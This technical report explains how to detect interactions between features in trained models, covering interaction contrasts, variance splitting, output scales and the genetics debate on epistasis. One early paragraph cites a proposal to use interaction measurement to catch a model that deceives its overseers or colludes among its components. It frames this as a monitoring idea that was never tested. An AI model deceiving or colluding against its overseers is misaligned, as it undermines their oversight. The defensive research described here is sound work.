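# Interventional and Observational Detection of Feature Interactions in Trained Models

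## What it means for two features to interact

During training, a neural network comes to represent properties of its inputs, such as that a text is in French or that a message names a weapon. Researchers call these properties features. Two features interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the other. For example, they interact in a moderation filter that raises an alarm about a weapon only if the message also expresses an intent to harm. They would not interact if the filter computed a score by adding a fixed number of points for the weapon and another fixed number for the intent.

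Observational methods for detecting interactions record a model's internal activity on many inputs and search the records for patterns. Interventional methods change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. The two approaches can produce different results for the same pair of features. Geneticists have debated the same distinction for decades, and much of what they learned applies here.

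MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. Their safety motivation for measuring them is collusion. If a model were deceiving its overseers, the deception might appear as an unexpected interaction between components that compute what the overseers will see. They report no test of this idea.

### The interaction contrast

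Take two features, A and B, and write 1 for present and 0 for absent, with A's digit first. Y is the output, so Y10 is the output with A present and B absent. The four possible outputs fill a two-by-two table:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | Y00 | Y01 |
| **A present** | Y10 | Y11 |

When B is absent, adding A changes the output by Y10 − Y00. When B is present, adding A changes it by Y11 − Y01. The interaction contrast, I, is the difference between those two effects:

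I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

If I is zero, A has the same effect with or without B. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so B's effect depends on A exactly as much as A's depends on B. I is also the difference between Y11 and the total of Y00, the separate effect of A, and the separate effect of B.

The alarm that needs both a weapon and an intent is a logical AND. Only Y11 equals 1, so I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Under OR, either feature is enough and adding the second doesn't change the output, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

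XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two features is present, so I = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. English negation works roughly this way. Let A be the word "not", B the choice of "bad" over "good", and Y 1 for an unfavourable verdict and 0 otherwise. Y is then 1 for "not good" and "bad", and 0 for "good" and "not bad". Adding "not" raises Y by 1 in front of "good" and lowers it by 1 in front of "bad", so no single number can describe its effect.

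Many features vary by degree, and the contrast also applies to them. MacLeod and colleagues work through an example where the output is the product of two inputs, x and y. Their measure of the interaction is (x − average x) × (y − average y) when the inputs are independent. This measure has the same four-term form as I, except that "absent" now means "replaced by random draws from the usual range of values".

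Ablation studies run in the opposite direction. To ablate a component is to replace its activity with zero, an average or a value from another input. The experimenter starts with everything in place, removes parts and records the harm, meaning the fall in the output. Removing A costs Y11 − Y01, removing B costs Y11 − Y10, and removing both costs Y11 − Y00. The damage contrast is the joint harm minus the sum of the separate harms:

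(Y11 − Y00) − (Y11 − Y01) − (Y11 − Y10) = −Y11 + Y10 + Y01 − Y00 = −I

So the two contrasts always have the same size and opposite signs.

| Rule | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I | Harm, A removed | Harm, B removed | Harm, both removed | Damage contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
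| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| A, unless B blocks it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Under AND, the output requires both parts. Removing either one destroys the output, so removing the other does no further damage and the damage contrast is negative. Under OR, either part is enough to produce the output, so the harm appears only when both are removed and the damage contrast is positive. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word doesn't change the classification, but replacing every word does. This report uses the table's sign convention throughout, with positive I and negative damage contrast when the output requires both parts, and negative I and positive damage contrast when either part is enough.

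The sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism, though. In the table's last row, B blocks A rather than backing it up, yet both contrasts match those for OR. Removing B alone distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the output when B blocks A and does nothing under OR. All four outputs are therefore worth keeping, not just the contrast.

The sign of I flips if an analyst counts the absence of B as the feature. Relabelling both features this way leaves I unchanged.

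### Watching a model and setting its parts

A large language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, and the numbers the model then computes for a particular input are its activations. Each token has a list of activations, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds its contribution to the stream.

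As its last step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers often define the output Y as the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

Nonlinearity makes interactions possible. MacLeod and colleagues note that a completely linear model has none, because every contribution adds to the rest. Two heads that write to the residual stream can interact only through a later nonlinear step, or because one head's output changes what the other computes.

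A feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a pattern across many neurons rather than the activity of a single one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern in the dictionary is an SAE feature, and researchers hope that it matches one property of the input. "Component" is a broader term for any part that an experimenter can change on its own, such as a neuron, a head or an SAE feature.

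Attention heads provide a real example of backup. In a well-known study of how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, researchers found "name mover" heads that copy the name to the output, and backup heads that seem to do this only when the main ones don't. Under OR, both parts are always active, whereas here the second starts when the first stops. A table of the four outputs could still look the same for both arrangements.

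Watching activations means running the model on many inputs, noting which features are present, and comparing the outputs. A probe, a classifier trained to read a property from recorded activations, is a tool for watching. Setting activations means overwriting some of them partway through a run, as ablation does, and letting the rest of the computation continue.

The difference matters because features tend to occur together. Suppose the moderation filter merely adds up points, and messages with both a weapon and an intent to harm usually also contain insults, which earn points of their own. In the records, the insults inflate Y11, so I comes out above zero although the filter has no interaction between weapon and intent. If an experimenter deletes only the weapon feature from a message's activations, the insults remain and the false interaction disappears. However, setting features can put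 a network into a state that no real input would produce, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to normal use.

### Two meanings of epistasis

Geneticists call interaction between genes epistasis, which literally means "standing upon". The word has had two meanings for about a century. Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, traces the first to the geneticist William Bateson, who seems to have coined the word in 1908. He used it for cases in which one gene masks the effects of another.

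In rabbits, one coat-colour gene can mask another. One gene determines whether the fur has any colour, and another determines whether that colour is grey or black. The second gene has no visible effect in an albino, so a cross between a grey rabbit and an albino can produce nine greys to three blacks to four albinos in the second generation. In Bateson's sweet peas, a cross between two white-flowered plants could give purple flowers because colour required a working variant of each of two genes, a logical AND. For each gene, three quarters of the next generation carry a working variant, so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 are coloured, a ratio of nine coloured to seven white. If a working variant of either gene had been enough, the ratio would have been fifteen to one.

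The rabbits also illustrate the point about labels. Let Y be 1 for grey fur. If we count albinism as a feature, it blocks grey fur and I = −1. If we count the working colour gene instead, grey fur requires two features at once and I = +1, even though the animals are the same.

Bateson's rivals, the biometricians, studied traits that vary continuously, such as height, and doubted that Mendel's discrete factors could explain them. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, showed that many such factors together could. Fisher chose the name "epistacy" for a "deviation from the addition of superimposed effects", where the combined effect of genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. One of Fisher's examples treats sex as a genetic factor, so any other factor that affects males and females to different extents counts as epistatic.

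Fisher's definition covers every departure from a sum, which includes far more than masking. It also comes from a different kind of calculation, in which Fisher split the effects of interacting genes across a whole population into an additive part that makes relatives resemble each other and a residue that behaves much like random measurement error. The spelling "epistacy" died out by the late 1950s, and "epistasis" came to mean both ideas.

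In 1995 James Cheverud and Eric Routman named the non-population sense physiological epistasis. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, distinguishes the physiological and statistical models by their reference points. A physiological model describes effects relative to one reference genotype, such as a parental strain in a cross. A statistical model describes them across a varied population, so its numbers change when gene variants become rarer or more common, even if every genotype still produces the same organism. Phillips thought the new name was too strong, because a model built up from a reference genotype is still a statistical abstraction and no closer to the actual physiology. That seems right, and it applies to ablation too, since a nonzero contrast shows that one effect depends on another but not how.

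Phillips later distinguished three senses of epistasis, which *A Developmental Systems Perspective on Epistasis* (Gutiérrez, 2009) restates. Functional epistasis is the molecular interaction between the genes' products. Compositional epistasis is the effect of swapping gene variants in a particular genetic context, close to what Cheverud and Routman called physiological epistasis. Statistical epistasis is epistasis in Fisher's sense. Authors use these terms differently, and Le Rouzic uses "functional" as another word for "physiological".

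The corresponding terms for models are physiological and statistical interaction. Physiological interaction is a dependence in the model's mechanism, regardless of how common each feature is. Statistical interaction is the part of the output's variation across a population of inputs that no sum of separate feature effects can explain. The choice between them has changed conclusions in genetics. Hansen (2013) reports that functional epistasis can strongly alter how a population responds to selection, while researchers who use the statistical representation have found hardly any significant role for gene interaction in evolution. Conversely, Niel, Sinoquet and colleagues (2015) warn in *A survey about methods dedicated to epistasis detection* that a statistical interaction does not automatically imply a biological one.

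### How far the comparison with genetics goes

The two fields line up as follows:

| Genetics | Trained models |
|---|---|
| Gene variant | Feature |
| Genotype | Internal state of the model on one input |
| Rest of the genotype (genetic background) | Everything else in the model while two features vary |
| Population | Distribution of inputs |
| Knockout of a gene | Ablation of a component |
| Trait | Output, such as a logit difference |

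Geneticists who study harmful mutations usually measure fitness starting from the intact organism. If Y11 is the fitness of the intact organism and Y00 that of the double knockout, the double knockout's deviation from the sum of the two single effects is again Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00. Positive epistasis for fitness therefore means positive I and a negative damage contrast. Gutiérrez lists "aggravating" as a common synonym for negative epistasis, where the joint harm exceeds the sum of the single harms, and "buffering" for positive epistasis, where it falls short of that sum. Two genes that back each other up thus count as aggravating, and two that need each other count as buffering, the reverse of what the words suggest.

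A model is much easier to experiment on than an organism. Two runs on the same input with the same settings produce the same activations, apart from rounding, so an experimenter can change one component and attribute the whole difference in output to that change. Phillips, explaining Fisher's preference for averages, notes that a natural population has far more possible genotypes than individuals, so most combinations never occur.

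A simulation may be the closest thing in genetics to an ablation study. In *Epistasis in a Model of Molecular Signal Transduction*, Pumir and Shraiman (2011) used a mathematical model of how light-sensitive cells in invertebrates respond to a single photon. They treated 16 of its parameters as genes with two variants each, computed the response for all 65,536 combinations, and repeated this for 20 random choices of variants. Effects were nearly additive when the two variants of each gene differed only slightly, but strong interactions appeared when the variants were far apart.

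In a smooth system, making every change ten times smaller makes the separate effects about ten times smaller and the pairwise interactions about a hundred times smaller. Deleting a component is often a large change, so an ablation can reveal an interaction that would be hard to detect with small adjustments to the same components.

A trained model has no equivalent of a list of genes. An organism's genome supplies the units, and a geneticist can knock out the same gene whose variants were counted in the population. In a model, a feature that someone tracks in the inputs may be spread over many components, and a single component may serve several features. Researchers have to find the units first, and the units in an SAE's dictionary depend on the dictionary's size and the SAE's training. Suppose one dictionary has separate entries for "weapon" and "intent to harm", and a larger one has a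 single entry for "armed threat". The first can show an AND between two features where the second shows one feature acting alone, even though both dictionaries describe the same model.

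## Why strong interactions can look additive in observed data

The interaction contrast I compares four outputs and does not depend on how often each combination of features occurs. Observational studies usually measure how much of the output's variation across many inputs an additive model (a sum of separate effects) can explain. This share depends on how common the features are, so an additive model can explain 98% of the variation in an output that follows an XOR rule.

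### Splitting the variance

Suppose feature A is present in a fraction p of inputs and feature B in a fraction q, independently of each other. Let A and B also stand for the numbers 1 (present) and 0 (absent). One formula then reproduces all four outputs:

Y = Y00 + (Y10 − Y00)A + (Y01 − Y00)B + I·AB

It is tempting to treat the last term as the interaction's contribution to the variance. But AB can be 1 only when A is 1, so it tends to rise and fall with A, and likewise with B. As *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) explains, a product is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and each averages zero. Subtracting the averages achieves this. Let a = A − p and b = B − q. Then AB = pq + qa + pb + ab, and the formula becomes

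Y = average of Y + E_A·a + E_B·b + I·ab

where

E_A = (Y10 − Y00) + qI and E_B = (Y01 − Y00) + pI

E_A is the average effect of A. Adding A changes the output by Y10 − Y00 in inputs without B, and by I more than that in the fraction q of inputs that contain B.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is p(1 − p) for a, q(1 − q) for b, and the product of those two for ab. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

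Variance of Y = p(1 − p)E_A² + q(1 − q)E_B² + p(1 − p)q(1 − q)I²

The terms with E_A and E_B are the additive part, and the term with I² is the interaction part. However, E_A and E_B also contain I, so much of an interaction's influence can end up in the additive part.

### XOR and AND at different frequencies

Under XOR, adding A to an input without B raises the output by 1, and I = −2. If both features have frequency p, each average effect is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5, the average effects are zero because adding A raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance. At p = 0.1, the additive part of the variance is 0.1152 and the interaction part is 0.0324, or 22% of the total. At p = 0.01, the interaction's share is 2%. I is still −2, but B is almost always absent, so adding A almost always raises the output by 1.

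Under AND, neither feature has any effect alone, so E_A = q, E_B = p and I = 1. The output is 1 for a fraction pq of inputs, so its total variance is pq(1 − pq). The interaction's share of this variance is (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

The table shows the interaction's share of the variance when both features have the same frequency:

| Rule | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
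| XOR | 2% | 22% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| AND | 98% | 82% | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| OR | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 82% | 98% |

OR is the mirror image of AND because its output is 0 only when both features are absent.

Interactions between rare features therefore do not always look additive. When two features are rare, the additive share of the variance depends on whether each has an effect without the other. Under XOR and OR, each does, and these individual effects account for most of the variance. Under AND, neither does, so the additive part explains almost none of it. When both features are very common, the additive share depends on whether removing one from an input that contains both changes the output.

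Recessive traits in human genetics match the AND row. People carry two copies of most genes, and a recessive trait appears only when both copies have the variant. In *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*, Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) put the non-additive share of the variance for such a trait at about 98% when the variant has a frequency of 0.01. They also found that damaging variants of the gene BTNL9 affect cholesterol in a mostly recessive way. An earlier study had detected the gene in Samoans with a purely additive model, which Lassen and colleagues attribute to the variant's frequency of 0.23 there. For a fully recessive trait, the formula gives an additive share of 37% at that frequency, compared with 2% at 0.01.

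Specialists also get this wrong. In *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, Mackay and Moore (2014) describe a disease that affects only people with two copies of each of two variants. They state that most of the genetic variance will be additive if the variants are rare. They are right that each variant's average effect would be tiny, but the disease is an AND over four gene copies. With random mating, independent genes and a frequency of 0.1 for each variant, only about 0.4% of the genetic variance is additive.

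When both features have frequency 0.01, the interaction accounts for 98% of the AND output's variance, but the total variance is only 0.0001. For any rule, the interaction part of the variance, p(1 − p)q(1 − q)I², is largest when both frequencies are 0.5. Moving both features from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the interaction's share of the AND output's variance to 33% but makes the interaction part more than 600 times larger, and so easier to detect.

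Hall and Ebert (2013), in *The genetics of infectious disease susceptibility*, point out that breeding experiments that cross two contrasting lines bring variant frequencies to about 0.5 in the second generation, even if the variants were very rare or very common in the wild. They argue that this raises the chance of finding epistasis and may have led researchers to overestimate its role in natural populations. Similarly, a balanced test set, in which each feature appears in half of the prompts, makes an interaction easier to find but gives a poor estimate of how much variance the interaction causes in ordinary use.

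### Correlated features and the choice of formula

The split above requires independent features. In the extreme case, a weapon and an intent to harm always occur together, so the records contain only Y00 and Y11. An AND, a plain sum and a rule that looks only at the weapon can all fit those two outputs exactly. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, describe how the same thing happens in genetics when variants of two genes always travel together, and variance caused by epistasis appears as variance from single genes. Correlation can also create a phantom interaction, one that is absent from the mechanism.

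Even when a function is known, different ways of writing its formula can suggest different effects. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) studied models that add up separate effects and pairwise interactions. One of their examples amounts to x + y + xy, which equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1. The first form appears to contain two separate effects and an interaction, while the second appears to contain only an interaction.

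The split above follows a convention called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which counts as interaction only the variance that no function of fewer variables can explain, given a stated distribution of inputs. When both inputs have a frequency of 0.5, the interaction parts of AND and OR are equal in size and opposite in sign, and both have the pattern of an XOR. Lengerich and colleagues stress that the resulting effects have meaning only together with the data distribution. The convention also assigns variance to the separate effects whenever it could be attributed either to them or to interaction, and geneticists disagree about what can be concluded from such a split.

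### The dispute in genetics

The argument over non-additive effects goes back to Fisher and the geneticist Sewall Wright. The two sides agree on most steps of the modern argument.

Hill and colleagues reviewed evidence from livestock, laboratory animals and people, and concluded that additive variance is typically over half of the genetic variance in real populations and often close to all of it. Part of their evidence comes from identical twins, who share all their gene variants, and fraternal twins, who share half on average. If gene effects add and a shared upbringing makes no difference, the correlation between identical twins should be twice the correlation between fraternal twins. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the correlations averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Interactions would push the ratio above two, because fraternal twins rarely share whole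 combinations of variants. A shared upbringing would push it below two. These effects could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues consider that unlikely.

Both sides also accept that genes interact. Biochemical pathways are full of dependencies, and experiments on fruit flies have found substantial epistasis. Hill and colleagues caution that some searches test so many combinations that they may overestimate it.

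Hill and colleagues reconcile these two observations through variant frequencies. If natural selection is absent and new mutations merely drift, most variants are either very rare or very common, and the distribution of frequencies is U-shaped. They calculated the additive share for several kinds of gene interaction under different frequency distributions:

| Genetic model | All frequencies 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
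|---|---|---|---|
| Two genes, XOR-like | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| Two genes, AND-like | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Two genes, OR-like | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| 100 genes, OR-like | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bateson's sweet peas, which needed a working variant of each of two genes for colour, follow the AND-like model. The non-additive remainder is all epistasis in the XOR-like row, but in the other rows it also includes dominance, an interaction between the two copies of a single gene. In the XOR-like model, the additive share falls from 88% when both variants have a frequency of 0.1 to 14% when both have a frequency of 0.4.

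The AND-like result is consistent with the 98% interaction share of a rare AND because it pools rare and common variants. A U-shaped distribution contains as many very common variants as very rare ones, and the common ones contribute far more variance under AND. For example, if one AND pair has frequencies of 0.01 and a separate pair has frequencies of 0.99, interaction accounts for 98% of the variance in the first pair but only 1% of the combined variance of both.

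Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation needs a roughly symmetric distribution. Selection can break the symmetry by keeping harmful variants rare. In their calculations, the additive share fell to 44% for harmful recessive variants. The 100-gene row is another exception, although they argue that such extreme models can't explain the observed resemblance between relatives.

Hill and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes (epistasis) are unlikely to produce much interaction variance. Other geneticists have treated epistasis as unimportant because its variance is small. Huang and Mackay (2016) reject that inference in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*. They accept the calculations but point out that additive variance is large because the method fits additive effects first and attributes only the remaining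 variance to interactions.

The order of fitting also matters for two binary features. Suppose the output is A + B and each feature equals 1 half the time. A regression on the product AB alone explains 67% of the variance, although the features do not interact, so anyone who fitted the product first could conclude that an additive system was mostly interactive. A regression on A + B explains the same 67% when the output is A AND B, because both figures are the squared correlation between A + B and AB.

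Huang and Mackay built equivalent codings for genetics. The usual coding counts copies of a variant as 0, 1 or 2. Their dominance coding uses 0, 2 and 2, so one copy counts as much as two. Another of their codings uses only products of pairs of genes. They simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 genes, drew the variant frequencies from a U-shaped distribution, and made the true effects additive, dominant or interactive. Whichever kind of effect was real, each coding almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance.

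Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise with the heights of 5,497 people. They assumed that the rarer variant of every gene was recessive, and they paired genes at random for the interaction coding. Both choices were arbitrary, yet each coding explained a substantial share of the variation in height, estimated to be even larger than the additive share. By the reasoning they criticise, this would show that additive effects on height are unimportant.

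Their demonstration shows that a large additive share of variance doesn't imply an additive mechanism. It doesn't undermine the 2008 calculations by Hill and colleagues, who never claimed that genes act additively. The additive coding is also slightly less arbitrary than the alternatives. In the simulations, it captured the most variance when the coding didn't match the true effects. Huang and Mackay suggest that this is because it requires no knowledge of which variants are dominant or which genes interact.

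### Measurements in monkeyflowers

Both analyses rely heavily on theoretical models. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus guttatus*, instead measured interactions directly and then calculated the variance they would produce. They studied seven loci (places in the genome) that affect the flowers of the yellow monkeyflower. For 11 of the 21 possible pairs of loci, they bred plants with all nine combinations of gene copies on an otherwise uniform genetic background, which is close to setting two features in a model while everything else stays fixed.

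They compared statistical models with and without interactions for four traits: flower width, pistil length, the distance between the male and female parts, and days to flowering. Including interactions significantly improved the fit for every trait, with p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.018. But the model with interactions has 44 extra parameters, and it scores better on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, for only one of the four traits.

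Monnahan and Kelly then drew 200 sets of variant frequencies from a uniform distribution and another 200 from a U-shaped one. Despite the interactions, the additive part averaged between 57% and 82% of the genetic variance, depending on the trait and the distribution. Before they corrected for measurement error, the range was 47% to 69%. Random errors inflate the interaction part because the calculation squares the estimated effects, so positive and negative errors both add variance.

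The interactions also produced part of the additive variance. With frequencies drawn from the uniform distribution, the additive variance of pistil length averaged 0.14 with the interactions included and 0.08 without them. For flower width, the averages were 0.29 and 0.23. The average effect of a single locus also varied with the frequencies of the others, and interactions sometimes reversed its sign, as E_A = (Y10 − Y00) + qI predicts. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* gives a version of this equation for many genes, in which a variant's average effect includes its interaction with every variant it interacts with, weighted by that variant's frequency.

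The monkeyflower figures cover only part of the possible epistasis because Monnahan and Kelly set the interactions for the ten unmeasured pairs to zero and left out those among three or more loci. They also used simulated frequencies, so the percentages don't describe an actual wild population.

### Predicting well and describing the mechanism

An additive model can predict very well even when the underlying mechanism contains many interactions. Breeders need to predict how selecting certain parents will change the offspring, and over the short term they can do this from additive variance. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* notes that non-additive effects contribute to the response to selection only as changing allele frequencies turn them into additive variance. Hill and colleagues therefore advise breeders to keep selecting on additive variation, and Huang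 and Mackay agree that the additive model remains the foundation for such predictions. For example, in *Genomic prediction of feed efficiency in boars by deep learning*, dominance accounted for at most 2.24% of the variation in feed efficiency, and pairwise epistasis accounted for none.

Large human genetic studies also support an additive model as an approximation. Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025), in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction effects*, examined 53 traits in about 300,000 people. They tested whether the effect of each of 15,601 variants already associated with a trait depended on the rest of the genome. Only 16 variants passed their strictest checks. For 15 of those, the interactions explained more variance than the variant's own additive effect, but never more than 1.4% of the trait's total variance. Ferreira,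 Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, used a different test and found 144 interactions across 52 of 97 traits, but they still accept that an additive model approximates most human traits well.

*Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* cites an analysis of 70 traits that estimated epistatic variance at a quarter to a half of the additive contribution. The analysis included too few people for the estimate to be accurate, so the total epistatic contribution remains uncertain.

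An additive fit can predict well on average but make large errors on rare feature combinations. In the XOR example with both frequencies at 0.01, the best-fitting sum explains 98% of the variance and is nearly exact when at most one feature is present. When both are present, it predicts 1.96, but the true output is 0. Only one input in 10,000 contains both features, so this error barely affects the overall fit.

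Wilkins, McHale and colleagues (2016), in *Survival of the Curviest*, make the same point about disease. They show that epistasis can explain nearly all of the difference between sick individuals and a healthy reference while contributing little to the variance of the whole population. This happens when effects are strongly non-additive in a region that contains few individuals. Mackay and Moore conclude that a patient wants to know the effect of their own combination of variants rather than a population average.

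An additive formula can also fail when the population changes. Under XOR, the average effect of A is 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of inputs that contain B, so the effect is +0.8 when 10% of inputs contain B and −0.8 when 90% do. A formula fitted to the first population would get the direction of A's effect wrong in the second, even though the mechanism is the same.

### Linear fits to a model's activations

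Suppose a researcher reads features from a language model's activations on many inputs, fits a sum of their separate effects to the logit difference, and finds that the sum explains 98% of the variance. The fit should predict well on similar inputs, but it doesn't show that the model adds the features together. An XOR of two features that each occur with frequency 0.01 would give the same figure.

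The genetic results don't transfer directly, because feature frequencies are distributed differently. A gene variant can be very rare or very common, whereas most SAE features are absent from most inputs, so the symmetry behind Hill and colleagues' explanation is missing. When features are rare, OR and XOR will look additive. AND will not, but other features can account for so much of the variance that an additive model still fits well. If the output also includes an independent feature with an effect of 1 and a frequency of 0.5, an additive model explains 99.96% of the variance even though it misses almost all of the AND. An additive model could similarly fit well while missing an alarm that requires both a weapon and an intent to harm.

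Genetic studies always contain variation from the environment, but a model run with fixed settings has almost no such noise. So if a sum of feature effects leaves 10% of the logit difference unexplained, the remainder must come from features the researcher didn't include, from features whose effects aren't proportional to their strength, or from interactions. The researcher can't tell which from the fit alone.

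The fitted coefficients are effects averaged over the observed inputs, so they depend on the input distribution as well as the model. One way to check for interactions is to refit the sum of feature effects on inputs where the features occur at different frequencies. If the features are independent and the model adds their effects, the coefficients should stay the same apart from sampling error. A larger change suggests an interaction, although it can also come from an unmeasured feature whose correlation with the measured features has changed.

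A more direct method is to average the output separately for each of the four combinations and calculate I from those averages. If the features are independent and nothing else varies with them, the result doesn't depend on p or q, whereas a variance share does. A variance share is therefore a poor measure of an interaction's strength in a language model unless it is reported with the frequencies. Collecting enough examples of the rarest combination is difficult, since at frequencies of 0.01, a million inputs contain only about 100 with both features. Huang and Mackay recommend that geneticists edit specific genes in a defined background instead of inferring gene action from variance. In a model, a researcher can likewise set the two features directly and create as many examples of each combination as the test needs.

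## Choosing the output scale

The interaction contrast measures departure from a sum, so it depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and features A and B each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. The four outputs are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and I is zero. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. On this scale, the four outputs are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and I is 0.28. The probability curve is nearly flat at −4 and steepest at 0, so the first feature added raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second raises it by 38, whichever order they are added in.

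Geneticists face the same choice with fitness. Suppose an organism has a fitness of 1, and two mutations reduce it to 0.8 and 0.7 separately and to 0.56 together. Under the additive null, the losses add, so the double mutant should have a fitness of 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and I = +0.06. Under the multiplicative null, each mutation multiplies fitness by a fixed factor, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and there is no interaction. The multiplicative null is equivalent to the additive null applied to log fitness. If the double mutant instead had a fitness of 0.53, the interaction would be positive against the additive null and negative against the multiplicative one, so a claim of "no interaction" has to specify the scale.

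Fisher called this problem "metrical bias" and supposed that a suitable transformation could often remove it, as Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025) recount in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*.

### Removable interactions and sign interactions

An interaction is removable if I becomes zero under some monotone rescaling of the output, meaning one that keeps larger values larger. If A raises the output with or without B, and B raises it with or without A, then Y00 is the lowest output and Y11 the highest. Stretching the top of the scale increases I and stretching the bottom decreases it, so some combination of the two brings I to zero. The same argument works for features that consistently lower the output.

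In a sign interaction, such as XOR, one feature reverses the direction of the other's effect. A strictly increasing rescaling of the output can change the size of a rise or a fall, but it can't turn one into the other, so the interaction contrast *I* keeps the same sign on every such scale.

No strictly monotone rescaling of the output can make a perfect AND additive, because A has no effect without B and a positive effect with B. An approximate AND, however, can be additive on another scale. For example, probabilities of 0.00005 with neither feature, 0.007 with either one alone and 0.5 with both look very much like an AND, but they correspond to logit differences of about −10, −5, −5 and 0, so each feature adds 5.

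The shape of the curve that maps one output scale to another determines which interactions it can create. Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of G × E*, prove a rule for outcomes that are additive on some original scale. If two factors both raise the outcome, a curve that steepens as it rises, such as an exponential, creates a positive interaction, while one that flattens, such as a logarithm, creates a negative one. If the factors push in opposite directions, the signs swap. When nearly all the interactions in a study follow this pattern, the choice of scale may be creating them.

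A consistent pattern among interactions doesn't prove that the output scale created them all. In simulations, taking logarithms or squares made more than 75% of interactions follow one pattern, even when real interactions in random directions explained more variance than the additive effects. An S-shaped curve can also create interactions of both signs, because it steepens in its lower half and flattens in its upper half.

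### Global epistasis

Finding a curve that removes one pair's interaction proves little, because an adjustable curve can nearly always do that. It is more informative if the same curve removes the interactions of many pairs. Geneticists call this pattern global epistasis. Effects add on a hidden scale, and the total then passes through one curve, g:

hidden score = baseline + sum of separate effects

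Y = g(hidden score)

Interactions that remain in the hidden score are called specific epistasis. In a protein, the hidden score might be the energy of binding to another molecule. The measured output then has a floor, where almost nothing binds, and a ceiling, where almost everything does.

Ignoring a curved output scale can produce false interactions among several mutations. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the totals through a gently flattening curve. An analysis that assumed additivity found interactions among as many as four mutations. They then examined seven real datasets in which earlier researchers had reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five of the seven had curved scales. After they corrected for the curvature, interactions among three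 or more mutations remained in all seven datasets and accounted for between 2.2% and 31% of the variation.

Sailer and Harms added up each mutation's average effect, fitted a curve relating those totals to the observed outputs, and then used the curve to straighten the data. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, object that averaging the effects first assumes there is no curve, so the fit can't recover the true one. Straightening also magnifies measurement noise near the floor and ceiling. Park, Metzger and Thornton instead estimated the separate effects and the two limits of an S-shaped curve together, minimising the total squared error. Across 20 protein datasets, including the curve raised the median share of variance that separate effects could predict in held-out data from 59% to 92%. It helped most where many variants were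 at the floor or ceiling.

A joint fit needs data on combinations of mutations, because with single mutations alone, a small measured effect could come from either a small hidden effect or a flat stretch of the curve. *MAVE-NN* (Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2022) found that a modest number of combinations is enough. For one protein, the curve could be recovered from all 1,045 single mutants and about 500 of the 530,737 measured double mutants.

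The wrong curve can hide real interactions or create false ones. In the opening example, the logit differences are additive, so the interaction of I = +0.28 measured on the probabilities is false. An analyst who assumed that effects multiply would take the logarithm of the probabilities and get I = −0.46, a false interaction of the opposite sign.

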